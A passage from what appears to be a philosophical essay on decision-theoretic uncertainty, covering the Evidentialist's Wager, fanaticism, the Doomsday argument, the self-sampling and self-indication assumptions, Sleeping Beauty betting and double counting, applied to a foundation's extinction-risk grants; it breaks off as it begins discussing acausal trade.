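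The second argument comes from MacAskill's *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). Suppose that the predictor is never wrong. In one case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box holds either a million doses of the cure or nothing. Under CDT, only the gum is at stake, and it seems reckless to risk a million lives for it. In another case, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either a million doses and a stick of gum or nothing. Now only the gum is at stake under EDT, while under CDT, leaving the transparent box means losing a million lives. It seems right to take one box in the first case and both in the second, although a follower of EDT would take one box each time and a follower of CDT would take both boxes each time. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when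 more was at stake under EDT.

In 2016, MacAskill thought that accounting for uncertainty between decision theories gave new reasons to prefer CDT. This is compatible with the Wager, because someone can believe CDT and still act on EDT when the stakes are higher under EDT.

In the third argument, a book arrives by time machine from the year 10,000. It sets out the correct decision theory with proofs that convince everyone who reads them, and it costs $5. An agent who faces Moral Newcomb and doesn't know which theory is right would be reckless not to buy it. But paying $5 and then taking one box is worse under EDT than just taking one box, and paying $5 and then taking both is worse under CDT than just taking both. So if she should simply do what the correct theory recommends, she should not buy the book.

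MacAskill and colleagues accept that only the second argument directly supports giving more weight to the theory with more at stake. The other arguments show that some sense of "should" depends on one's uncertainty. Someone who follows the theory she finds most likely, and uses the other only to break ties, would also reach both obvious verdicts about the $980,000.

### Comparing stakes across theories

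An agent who wants to weigh the stakes under both theories has to measure them on the same scale. Finding such a scale is a serious problem for people who are unsure about morality. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights may disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, and neither view includes a common measure for lives lost and rights violated.

MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT differ over which probabilities to use, so an agent can use the same values with both. If a moral view supplies the values, as in Moral Newcomb, a life saved is worth the same under either theory. If the values must come from the agent's own preferences, a theorem by James Joyce lets one look at her preferences given something she was already certain of, such as "it will rain or it won't". EDT and CDT agree about these preferences, because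 supposing such a statement changes nothing.

A causal decision theorist may suspect that this scale guarantees a win for EDT. Something similar happens in population ethics with the total view, which ranks worlds by total welfare, and the average view, which ranks them by average welfare. Suppose we set the scale so that the two views give equal importance to a benefit in a world with one person. In a world with ten billion people, giving everyone that benefit is then ten billion times as important on the total view as on the average view, so anyone who hedges will practically always follow the total view.

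MacAskill and colleagues use a case called Evil Twin to show that their scale does not have this effect. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds either $20,000 for the same charity or nothing, depending on the usual 99% reliable prediction. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and is certain to make the same choice as her. He gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes the good done by one dollar given to the charity.

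Without the twin, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800 under EDT, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $30,000 + 0.99 × $10,000 = $10,200, a difference of $9,600. The twin's choice halves this difference to $4,800. Under CDT, the agent can't affect her twin, so taking both boxes is worth $10,000 more with or without the twin. An agent who hedges would take one box if her credence in EDT were above about 51% without the twin, or about 68% with the twin.

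So correlation can lower the stakes under EDT, but it usually won't when there are many correlated agents, because their combined effect will rarely cancel most of the good the agent does herself. With ten evil twins, for example, taking one box would, under EDT, be $38,400 worse than taking both. The stakes would then be higher under EDT than under CDT, though the right choice would be the same under both.

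Another way to set the scale is to adjust each theory's values so that theories with equal credence have equal influence on the decision. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses this method for moral theories. If the director applied it to decision theories, correlated agents would not give EDT any more influence, and the Wager would fail. When there are only two options, she would follow whichever theory she found more likely. Baker rejects the method because it ignores how much is at stake. His example is someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a light-hearted religion that teaches people to take it easy. Under this method, Dudeism's case for going bowling would count as much as Singer's case for famine relief.

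### Uncertainty about how to hedge

The agent may also be unsure whether and how to hedge. If uncertainty about EDT and CDT should affect what she does, presumably uncertainty about rival rules for hedging should too. She would then need a rule for choosing between those rules, another for choosing between rules of that kind, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge. They cite work on the regress by Philip Trammell and Christian Tarsney and assume that some solution exists.

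One could stop the regress at the first step by accepting what Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, someone who doesn't know which decision theory is true should still follow the true one, and there is nothing more to say about what she should do. If CDT is true, she should take both boxes in Moral Newcomb, whatever her credence in CDT. But hard externalists can't explain why she should buy the book from the future.

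Many philosophers who write about moral uncertainty hold that people morally should follow the true moral theory, but that it can be rational for them to hedge. With decision theories, the recommendation to follow the true theory and the recommendation to hedge would both be about rationality. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating "do what causes the most good" and "do what is the best evidence of good" as two moral theories, so that uncertainty between them is moral uncertainty. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for every choice between EDT and CDT.

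Another alternative to hedging is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most likely. It requires no common scale across theories, and inventing enormous stakes cannot sway someone who follows it. But an agent with 51% credence in CDT would have to risk a million lives for a stick of gum if CDT favoured doing so. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) gives the comparison of seat belts, which people wear even though they will probably not crash. The rule's recommendations also depend on how one counts theories. Someone with 40% credence in CDT, 30% in EDT and 30% in FDT would follow CDT, even though she has 60% credence that a noncausal theory is right.

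Any solution that requires certainty about hedging will be hard to defend, because the agent should have some credence in My Favourite Theory. That credence is harmless only if she chooses between hedging and My Favourite Theory on some basis other than which rule is her favourite. If she again gives more weight to the rule with more at stake, hedging will tend to win, but a follower of My Favourite Theory would say that this assumes what needs to be proved.

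### Giving EDT no credence

An agent with no credence in EDT would multiply its stakes by zero. Some critics think we should give EDT no credence because of XOR blackmail, in which a follower of EDT pays $1,000 for a sign that her house has no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can systematically exploit followers of EDT, because such followers cannot consider breaking a correlation between their acts and the world.

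A single bad verdict hardly justifies certainty that a theory is false. By that standard, the agent would also have to rule out CDT, because its followers refuse to buy the coin that could save them from Death, and FDT, because its followers take the box with the bomb. If she gives EDT a credence of 0.1% instead of zero, about 11,000 weakly correlated agents are enough for the Wager in Moral Newcomb. She can also drop EDT and base the Wager on FDT, whose followers refuse the blackmailer but still take one box.

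XOR blackmail is a more serious problem for hedging itself. According to EDT, paying after receiving the letter is $999,000 better than refusing, while according to CDT it is $1,000 worse. An agent who divides her credence between these two theories and multiplies credences by stakes will pay whenever her credence in EDT is above 0.1%. This is true even without considering any correlated agents, and even if she is 99% confident that paying is a waste of money. Someone who is sure that paying is wrong must either have a very low credence in EDT or reject this way of hedging. If she hedges this way to take EDT seriously about near-copies, she must also give weight to its least plausible recommendations.

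### Good and evil twins

The Wager also depends on what correlated agents want. Suppose the agent thinks that distant beings who reason as she does could have any goals. For every good twin who shares her values, there might be an evil twin who wants the opposite and does as much harm as the good twin does good. Their effects would cancel out, and the stakes under EDT would return to 8.8 lives.

MacAskill and colleagues respond to similar worries by saying that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. It would be, but the agent has to act on the balance she expects. Suppose she thinks the twins are equally likely to be 60% good and 40% evil or the reverse. She can be certain that the numbers of good and evil twins differ, but the expected difference is still zero, so her choice has no expected benefit through the twins.

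She therefore needs some reason to expect more good twins than evil ones, but a weak reason is enough. If she finds the good majority 50.1% likely and the evil majority 49.9% likely, the expected difference is 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.04% of all the twins. With 10^14 twins who are each shifted by 1%, her taking one box is evidence of an expected net gain equal to 400 million good twins doing the same. She also has better reasons than this, since evolution, as we saw, probably makes agents who want extinction rare, and she knows that at least one agent, herself, combines her way of reasoning with her values.

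She might want to learn more about the balance of good and evil twins before choosing, in which case her evil twins would investigate too. If they all discover that good twins are in the majority, she learns that most twins share her values, while an evil twin learns that most oppose his. They then have different reasons for choosing, so her choice may no longer be much evidence of his. Her choice could then be correlated mainly with those of agents who share her values, though it is hard to say how reliable this is when the twins are imperfect copies with different evidence.

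### Infinitely many correlated agents

If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many correlated agents, the exact credence in EDT no longer matters. MacAskill and colleagues show this with Expected Catching Up, the rule described earlier on which one compares expected values inside a growing sphere. Under CDT, one life is at stake however large the sphere is. Under EDT, the stakes grow with the number of correlated agents inside it. If n of them are each shifted by 1%, and q is the agent's credence in EDT, then taking one box is better once

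q × 8.8 × (1 + 0.01n) > (1 − q) × 1

For any q above zero, some sphere is large enough to satisfy this, and all larger spheres satisfy it too. If q is 10^-100, n has to be about 10^101. If a life counted for more under CDT, even a trillion times as much, the sphere would only have to be larger. The agent also doesn't have to multiply credences by stakes. Before acting on EDT, she could require its stakes to be some finite number of times larger than those under CDT, and however large that number was, some sphere would meet the requirement.

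As with Wilkinson's argument for risk neutrality, she doesn't need to be sure that the universe is infinite either, because the expected stakes under EDT still grow without limit if the probability of this is above zero. Treutlein notes that any nonzero credence in EDT may also justify taking evidential cooperation with distant agents seriously.

In an infinite universe, the stakes in favour of taking one box grow without limit if the agent expects even a slight majority of good twins over evil twins. A slight majority of evil twins has the same effect in favour of taking both boxes. If she expects an exact balance, the twins add nothing and the comparison is again 8.8 lives against one. Small errors in her beliefs about distant agents can therefore reverse which option she should take, however confident she is in CDT.

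The conflict with the Pareto principle described earlier also affects the Wager. If the people anti-correlated agents save were closer to the agent than the people correlated agents save, two-boxing would be the better choice, even though nobody's welfare would be different. Someone who keeps the Pareto principle may be unable to compare many infinite worlds. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone who wants to be able to compare them will probably accept a view that supports the Wager.

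### Whether the Wager is fanatical

An argument that works at any credence above zero looks like Pascal's mugging, with a decision theory in place of the mugger. Baker argues that anyone who hedges across moral theories by expected value faces this problem. In his example, an agent is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory, on which the first option is worth 10 and the second 5. She gives 0.001% credence to another theory, on which the first is worth 5 and the second a million. The expected values are about 10 and 15, so she chooses the second option, following a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

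With finite numbers, the Wager can be much less extreme than this. EDT has intelligent and well-informed defenders, so a credence of 1% or 10% is reasonable. At that credence, a few thousand correlated agents are enough for the Wager to work. By contrast, Pascal's credence in the mugger was 10^-16. Someone who ignores probabilities below Condorcet's threshold of about 10^-5 would ignore the mugger but could not ignore EDT on those grounds.

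With infinitely many correlated agents, the stakes under EDT would outweigh any finite stakes under CDT, even for someone with only moderate credence in EDT. In MacAskill's second case, it seemed right to take both boxes because a million lives were at stake under CDT and only a stick of gum under EDT. But if infinitely many correlated agents face the same choice and gum has any value at all, the stakes under EDT are infinitely many sticks of gum. By the Wager's reasoning, an agent with 99% credence in CDT should then leave a million doses behind. A defender of the Wager can reply that our intuition about the case ignores the correlated agents, but this reply weakens one of the main arguments for hedging, which relied on the same intuition.

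The agent could limit how much any theory's stakes can count, for example by never counting anything as worth more than 100. In Baker's example, the moderate theory then wins. But she would also ignore any differences above the limit. Suppose she is 49% confident in a theory on which one option is worth 100,000 and the other nothing, and 51% confident in a theory on which the second is worth 10,000 and the first nothing. Under the limit both figures become 100, so she chooses the second option, even though ten times as much is at stake on the first theory and she finds the two almost equally likely. She should also be unsure whether there is any such limit. If she weighs that question by stakes too, the view without a limit will dominate, and Baker points out that the reasoning in the Wager would support this.

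She could instead ignore theories that she knows are false, even if she has some credence in them. Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false, and it seems similarly doubtful that we know EDT to be false. If we knew that one shouldn't pay in XOR blackmail, we would know that EDT is false as a complete theory, but not that every kind of noncausal reasoning is mistaken.

Makins notes that hedging is attractive because it responds to stakes, which is also why an improbable theory can swamp the others. His solution for moral uncertainty is to ask how much one would want an option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. A director who cares more about people on Earth than about strangers in distant galaxies could use this approach to give the strangers less weight. It wouldn't help her if she cares about everyone equally, and MacAskill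 and colleagues address the Wager only to people who do.

### What hedging adds to the case for a grant

Hedging doesn't change the foundation's choice when EDT and CDT agree. The extinction-risk grant was ten times better than the health grant under CDT, and counting correlated agents under EDT multiplied the value of both by the same number. A risk-neutral director who assumes this makes the extinction-risk grant whatever her credences in the two theories.

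The theories disagreed about the vaccine reserve in the case where it went ahead only if she contributed. Contributing was then worth 10,000,000 − 401,000 = 9,599,000 lives under EDT, while the health grant was worth 1,000 more lives under CDT. If she hedges by multiplying each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she contributes when her credence in EDT is above about 1 in 9,600. She has to be right about how many of the other foundations will contribute, but the argument doesn't require an infinite universe or alien foundations.

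For a single grant, the expected value under hedging can be written as

Hedged value = causal value + credence × noncausal addition

The credence to use depends on which theories count the link. For near-copies, the director can add her credences in EDT, FDT and UDT, but for foundations that merely have similar backgrounds she can use only her credence in EDT. Suppose she has 80% credence in CDT, 15% in FDT and 5% in EDT. In the earlier example, her choice to make the extinction-risk grant was evidence of nine more such grants from near-copies and 198 more from foundations with similar backgrounds. If none of those 198 depend on a shared way of deciding, she should count

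1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.05 × 198 = 12.7 grants

More than 90% of this total comes from correlated foundations, although she is 80% confident that they shouldn't count at all. The reduction in risk is now 1.27 × 10^-11 instead of 10^-12.

This chance is still below the threshold of the director who ignores chances smaller than 1 in 10^10. Even if all her noncausal credence were in EDT, she would need about 48% credence in it for these foundations to raise the chance to her threshold. The Wager is therefore much weaker for someone who discounts small probabilities, if she multiplies the chance by her credence in each theory before comparing it with the threshold. To reach the threshold, she would need to include many more correlated agents. With the 10^12 matching worlds considered earlier, the chance of averting at least one extinction is 63% under EDT, or about 0.6% after multiplying by a 1% credence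 in EDT.

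## Treating a decision as evidence that humanity will survive or die out

So far, the director's choice has been evidence about what other people will do. Under EDT, it can also be evidence about whether humanity will survive, independently of anything she or people like her achieve. In the Doomsday argument, one revises the probability of survival based only on when one was born. A follower of EDT who accepts this argument can seem to prevent disasters just by making plans.

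### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and John Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published versions of it in 1989 and 1993. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever have lived, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose someone considers wars, asteroids and other dangers, and gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. She then takes into account her birth rank, her place in the order of all human births, which is about 60 billion for people alive today.

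The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in some class, which philosophers call the reference class. If the reference class is all humans, her chance of having exactly this birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Her birth rank is therefore a thousand times more likely on the smaller total, and Bayes's theorem gives

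P(200 billion | birth rank) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%

In a chapter also called *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom compares this to drawing a ball from an urn that contains either ten balls or a million, numbered from 1. If both possibilities are equally likely at first and the ball is number 7, the urn almost certainly contains ten. This inference is uncontroversial for urns, but it is disputed whether a person should treat herself as a randomly drawn ball.

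Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts a probability. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million probability of the smaller total ends up at about 0.1%. He also thought that people could still improve their chances, and that a higher risk was a reason to try harder.

A higher risk has the opposite effect for the foundation. Suppose that extinction would leave the total at 200 billion, that survival would raise it to 10^16, and that the risk is 20% before the director considers her birth rank. Her birth rank is 50,000 times more likely if humanity dies out soon, so her probability of survival falls from 80% to about 0.008%. Lowering the initial risk by one in a trillion raises the probability of survival by only 5 in 10^16. Under EDT, the extinction-risk grant is worth 5 lives instead of 10,000.

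Even with 10^32 future lives, the grant is still worth about 5, because SSA divides the odds of survival by the same number that multiplies the value of survival. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also divide the probability of a total population N by N, and they regard this as a mild penalty on very large values. The penalty may be mild for someone estimating N, but in an expected-value argument about extinction it cancels the astronomical value of survival.

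### The self-indication assumption

The most common reply adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits Dennis Dieks with noticing that SIA cancels the Doomsday argument. In Bostrom's example, the odds in favour of 200 trillion people start at 19 to 1. SIA multiplies them by a thousand, because there are a thousand times as many people one might have been. Updating on one's birth rank then divides them by a thousand, which returns the probability of the smaller total to 5% and the value of the foundation's grant to 10,000 lives.

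Olum defends SIA with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms after heads or a thousand after tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The probability of heads is then 99% under SSA alone, but 50% if SIA applies too. Olum compares this to an experimenter who draws ten or a thousand subjects at random from a large pool. Being drawn at all is evidence of tails, and having a low room number cancels that evidence. To reach 99%, you would have to think the experimenter was certain to include you whatever the coin showed, which could be true of at most nine other people.

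SSA also makes the answer depend on the reference class in a way that Olum finds strange. Suppose that after tails God puts chimpanzees in all but the first ten rooms. You know you are human, but your probability of heads is about 99% if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 50% if they don't.

SIA has a serious problem of its own, which Bostrom illustrates with the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to find out which is true when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely.

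Brewer and colleagues find a similar problem with a related method that often gives the same results as SIA and SSA combined. Suppose a prisoner who knows nothing about astronomy has no idea, even to within many orders of magnitude, how often life arises on suitable planets. Under this method, her own existence alone would make her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one in a thousand of them.

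Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reply in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* that Olum's defence of SIA fails, but that one can reject SIA and still find the Doomsday argument inconclusive. Bostrom also holds that the argument fails if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations, because a larger human population would then make one more likely to be human, which offsets the Doomsday shift. A director who counts 10^14 agents in distant civilisations therefore can't also apply the full shift, at least if those agents belong to her reference class.

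### Plans that seem to prevent disasters

SSA has stranger results when people can choose how many descendants they will have. In one of Bostrom's stories, the first two humans, Adam and Eve, know that if Eve has a child, billions of people will follow. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because having a child would make them extraordinarily early humans. If a child would lead to two billion people in total, and the chance of pregnancy is 50% on ordinary evidence, SSA lowers that chance to about one in a billion.

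Adam then uses the same reasoning to avoid hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If the deer comes, they are the only two humans ever. If it doesn't, they are two among two billion. By this reasoning, the odds that the deer will come are 10^-4 to 10^-9, or 100,000 to one. Eve even uses it to make the queen of spades the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled, by resolving to have a child unless that card is on top.

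Bostrom's most realistic case is about UN++, an all-powerful world government in 2100. Astronomers warn it of possible nearby gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening, that would damage human settlements without ending humanity. UN++ resolves to build a vast number of space colonies if a burst happens. If there is only one potential burst, and the colonies would multiply the number of humans who ever live by a thousand, the odds of the burst fall from 9:1 to 0.009:1, a probability of about 0.9%.

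Bostrom argues that the resolution indicates that the burst won't happen but doesn't prevent it, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Adam should expect a deer given his resolution, but it doesn't follow that a deer would have come if he had made the resolution. We know that billions of people came after him, so we would give the deer its usual 1 in 10,000 chance and conclude that he would almost certainly have been disappointed. Adam can't adopt our estimate, because he doesn't know that we will exist.

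Bostrom doesn't count Adam's mistake against SSA, since any rule for reasoning about probabilities will mislead a few people in exceptional positions. He still finds the results deeply counterintuitive, and suggests that a version of SSA with a narrower reference class might avoid them. Olum thinks it would be simpler to reject any reasoning that gives people such powers. Adding SIA removes these powers, because SIA gives more weight to possibilities with more observers, and a burst followed by colonies would mean a thousand times as many.

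If UN++ follows EDT and uses SSA, it should adopt the plan. Suppose the burst would kill a billion people. UN++ expects 900 million deaths without the plan and about 9 million with it, so it would accept enormous sacrifices to adopt the plan. Under CDT, the plan is worth only what the colonies themselves are worth. But Bostrom notes that on some theories of causation, a long enough series of such coincidences would itself count as causation. UN++ could then infer from its own choice that it had this causal power, so under CDT it should do whatever it initially guesses it will do.

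A follower of UDT doesn't use her birth rank when she compares policies. The chance of a burst is 90% with or without the plan, so she sees no benefit in it. This seems right. In a thousand possible histories where UN++ adopts the plan, the burst happens in about 900, although the government was 99% confident each time that it would not.

### Evidence from one's own effort

Nobody can make such plans yet, but the director's grant might be evidence about survival in a more ordinary way. Suppose she thinks her civilisation is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful civilisations have a 90% chance of surviving, and careless ones have a 50% chance. In careful civilisations, 20% of foundations like hers make extinction-risk grants, compared with 10% in careless ones.

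If she makes the grant, the probability that her civilisation is careful rises to two-thirds, and the probability that it survives is 76.7%. If she doesn't, the probabilities are 47% and 68.8%. The difference in survival probability, 7.8 percentage points, is about 80 billion times larger than the grant's causal effect.

This assumes that her own choice is her only evidence. If she has already seen what other foundations do, her choice adds much less. In the table, 20% of the foundations she has observed made extinction-risk grants, and foundations in a given kind of civilisation decided independently of each other.

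| Other foundations observed | Increase in the probability of survival, given her grant | Worth in expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 percentage points | 8 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 0.29 percentage points | 3 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^-20 | 0.0001 |

After a thousand observations, she is practically certain that her civilisation is careful, so the good news from her own grant is worth far less than the 10,000 lives it saves causally. The news is also worth much less if she can already tell from her inclinations what she would learn from her choice, as in the tickle defence.

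A follower of CDT can accept every figure in the table as a forecast. Once she has made the grant, she and anyone who hears about it should be more optimistic about survival. She denies only that this optimism was a reason to make the grant. Her objection is Lewis's complaint about managing the news, which Isaacs and Levinstein think doesn't apply to FDT.

The director can test how much her argument depends on the grant's value as good news by imagining a useless act that would be equally good evidence. Suppose that careful civilisations also tend to build monuments to future generations. If most of the grant's value to her is the good news, a monument should seem almost as good, although it protects nobody. A follower of EDT can reply that a monument built only for the sake of good news isn't evidence of carefulness, since careful people build them for other reasons. Oesterheld's rule about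 reasons supports this reply, and it applies equally to the grant. Her choice may be evidence that her civilisation is careful if she makes the grant to lower the risk, but it is much weaker evidence if she makes it for the good news.

Success in preventing a catastrophe can also be evidence of a worse future. *How are the mentioned first and second objections distinct?*, a comment on the EA Forum, points out that someone's work to prevent nuclear war saves the world only if there would otherwise have been a nuclear war. If her work did prevent one, she probably lives in a world prone to war, and its future may be worse than average.

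Suppose that peaceful and warlike worlds are equally likely, that peaceful worlds have a 1% risk of extinction through nuclear war and a future worth 10^16 lives, and that warlike worlds have a 19% risk and a future worth 10^15 lives. If a programme prevents the same share of nuclear wars in both, 95% of the worlds it saves will be warlike. The average future it saves is worth 0.05 × 10^16 + 0.95 × 10^15 = 1.45 × 10^15 lives. A programme that deflects asteroids saves both kinds of world equally often, so the average future it saves is worth 5.5 × 10^15 lives, nearly four times as much.

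This correction matters under CDT as well as EDT. A follower of CDT weighs each hypothesis about what her work would cause, and her work is more likely to prevent a war in a warlike world. She can reason this way without treating her choice as evidence of anything. The bad news is therefore harder to dismiss than the good news about careful civilisations. It reduces the value of a grant in proportion to how strongly the danger is connected with how the future would go.

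### Whether our influence is suspicious

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) bases a Doomsday argument on influence instead of birth rank. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to her would make to the total value of human history. If we live in the time of perils, people alive now are more important than almost anyone who will come later.

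Mogensen assumes that 10 billion people share this importance, and compares a total of 100 billion humans with a total of 100 trillion. The important people make up 10% of the smaller total and 0.01% of the larger. Under SSA, being one of them is a thousand times more likely if the total is the smaller one, which again raises a 5% probability of early extinction to 98%.

Mogensen thinks that SIA defeats the original Doomsday argument but not this one. SIA favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand. Knowing "I am here now", in a place that exactly one person occupies on either hypothesis, favours the smaller total by the same factor and so cancels SIA's effect. Learning one's birth rank then adds no evidence, because anyone whose place is occupied on both hypotheses must be among the first 100 billion people, and her exact position among them is equally likely on both. But "I am here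 now" doesn't imply that one is important. He concludes that importance is new evidence for early extinction, and that using SIA against it again would be double counting.

His own numbers don't support this conclusion. Once someone knows that she is among the first 100 billion people, her chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10%, whether or not trillions of people come later. Her importance therefore favours neither hypothesis, even though her location doesn't imply it. SIA seems to cancel Mogensen's argument as completely as it cancels the original one. Someone who uses SSA without SIA still assigns a 98% probability to early extinction, but she had already reached that figure from her birth rank.

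Mogensen avoids the argument's conclusion by suggesting that people alive now may have almost no influence over the long-run future, because the problems are too complex for anyone's efforts to change the odds. We would then not be unusually important even if the danger is about to pass. He leans towards this view but isn't sure what it implies about priorities. If he is right, one in a trillion may be far too high an estimate of what the foundation's grant achieves. Expecting the danger to continue does little to avoid the conclusion, because humanity would then probably not last long anyway.

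### Sleeping Beauty's bets

People who disagree about SSA and SIA often test them on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and give her a drug in between that makes her forget Monday, so she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. Under SSA, with her actual wakings as the reference class, she gives tails a probability of 1/2. Under SIA, she gives it 2/3, because two of the three equally likely wakings follow tails.

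Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, supposes that each time she wakes, somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let x be the price. She can't tell her wakings apart, so if she buys once after tails, she buys twice. Her average result per experiment is therefore

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is zero when x is 2/3, so a policy of buying makes money only at lower prices. This table gives the highest price she will pay under each combination of rules.

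| Decision theory and rule | Expected gain from buying, as she sees it | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 4/5 |

A follower of CDT considers only the ticket in front of her, and SIA makes up for this by giving tails more probability. A follower of EDT knows that if she buys now, she also buys at any other waking, so her stakes double after tails. Armstrong notes that EDT with SSA generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with SIA. A follower of EDT who uses SIA counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes. She therefore considers £0.80 a fair price for the ticket, but at that price she spends an average of 1.5 × £0.80 = £1.20 per experiment and receives only £1, a loss of £0.20.

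The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that these pairings also protect Beauty from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty follows CDT and uses SSA. On Sunday, she pays £15 for a ticket that pays £30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, a bookmaker offers her £11 in return for a promise to pay him £20 if the coin landed tails. She accepts because she considers heads and tails equally likely. After heads, she loses £15 and gains £11, for a net loss of £4. After tails, she gains £15 but loses £9 twice, for a net loss of £3. If she follows EDT instead, she takes into account that she would lose £9 twice after tails, and refuses the bets offered at her wakings.

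Pairing EDT with SSA doesn't always protect against Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a variant of the problem in which followers of EDT accept a Dutch book whether they use SSA or SIA. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) defends pairing CDT with SIA for additive problems, which include typical Dutch books. In these problems, an agent who follows CDT and gives heads a probability of 1/3 always maximises her total expected payout. In more complicated games, even correct probabilities may not help her coordinate with her other wakings. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares the bets to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where followers of CDT do badly whatever probabilities they use.

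*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) points out that these arguments also assume Beauty should maximise expected value, so they are weaker evidence about how a risk-averse director should reason.

Armstrong concludes that bets can't settle the dispute over probabilities, and that it doesn't need to be settled. His anthropic decision theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would give to each possible world. An agent looks for a link between her decisions and other agents' decisions that will be true if they all believe it, such as "we will all choose alike", then maximises expected utility given that link.

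How much Beauty should pay then depends on what she values. If she cares about the total her wakings receive, she should pay up to 2/3. If she treats her wakings as separate people and cares about their average, she should pay only up to 1/2, because two gains of 1 − x average to 1 − x. In the second case she bets like someone who uses SSA, although she assigns the coin the same probabilities in both cases.

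We can apply the same idea to the Doomsday argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that one person alive today gives the smaller number a probability of 5%. Somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the smaller number is correct. If she wants to maximise total wealth, she will pay up to 5p for it. If she wants to maximise average wealth across all humans who ever live, she will pay up to 98p, because a loss shared among 200 trillion people lowers the average a thousand times less than the same loss shared among 200 billion. She then bets as if early extinction were likely, even though she still gives it a probability of 5%. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

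### Counting similar civilisations twice

Anyone who combines noncausal reasoning with SIA risks double counting. Suppose the director assigns a probability of one in a million to a theory on which a thousand civilisations exactly like hers exist, and thinks that hers is the only one if the theory is false. She is considering a shield. If the theory is true, the shield will save ten lives in each civilisation that builds it, but if the theory is false, it will cause one death. The directors of all the matching civilisations will make the same choice.

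| How she counts the other civilisations | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.00001 | 1 |
| In the stakes only | 0.01 | 1 |
| In the probabilities only | 0.01 | 1 |
| In both | 10 | 1 |

If she counts the similar civilisations once, the shield is a bad idea by a factor of a hundred. If she uses SIA to make the crowded universe a thousand times more likely, and then uses EDT to multiply the stakes by a thousand, the shield looks like a good idea by a factor of ten. In general, this double counting gives a universe with N similar civilisations a weight of N² instead of N, so with 10^12 civilisations the error is a factor of a trillion.

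This error doesn't affect her comparison of the extinction-risk grant with the health grant if each grant's value is the same in every world, because the extra factor cancels out. It matters when an option does better in crowded universes than in empty ones, or when she weighs EDT against CDT. In the Evidentialist's Wager, for example, she might use SIA to argue that many correlated agents probably exist. If she then multiplies the stakes under EDT by their number, she needs to check that she hasn't already counted that number in the probabilities.

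A decision-maker who uses CDT with SIA avoids the error, but she would defect against a copy of herself. EDT with SSA also avoids it if the reference class includes only agents in her own position. If the class includes everyone who ever lives, EDT with SSA would lead UN++ to fight gamma rays by promising to build colonies. She can instead use the probabilities an outsider would assign and count every linked decision in the stakes, as in anthropic decision theory and UDT. The 10^14 correlated agents are then counted only once, in the stakes, and the probability of extinction still depends only on the ordinary evidence.

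## Threats and bargains between agents that never meet

In the examples so far, distant agents matter because they tend to choose as the director does. An agent who can predict what she will do could also respond to it, by helping her if she will help in return or harming her if she won't. An exchange of this kind between agents who can't affect each other is called acausal trade.

Suppose two civilisations are too far apart to exchange signals. Each can give up something worth 1 to itself to create something worth 3 to the other. Both gain if both help, but neither will ever see what the other did. A bargain between them has three conditions:

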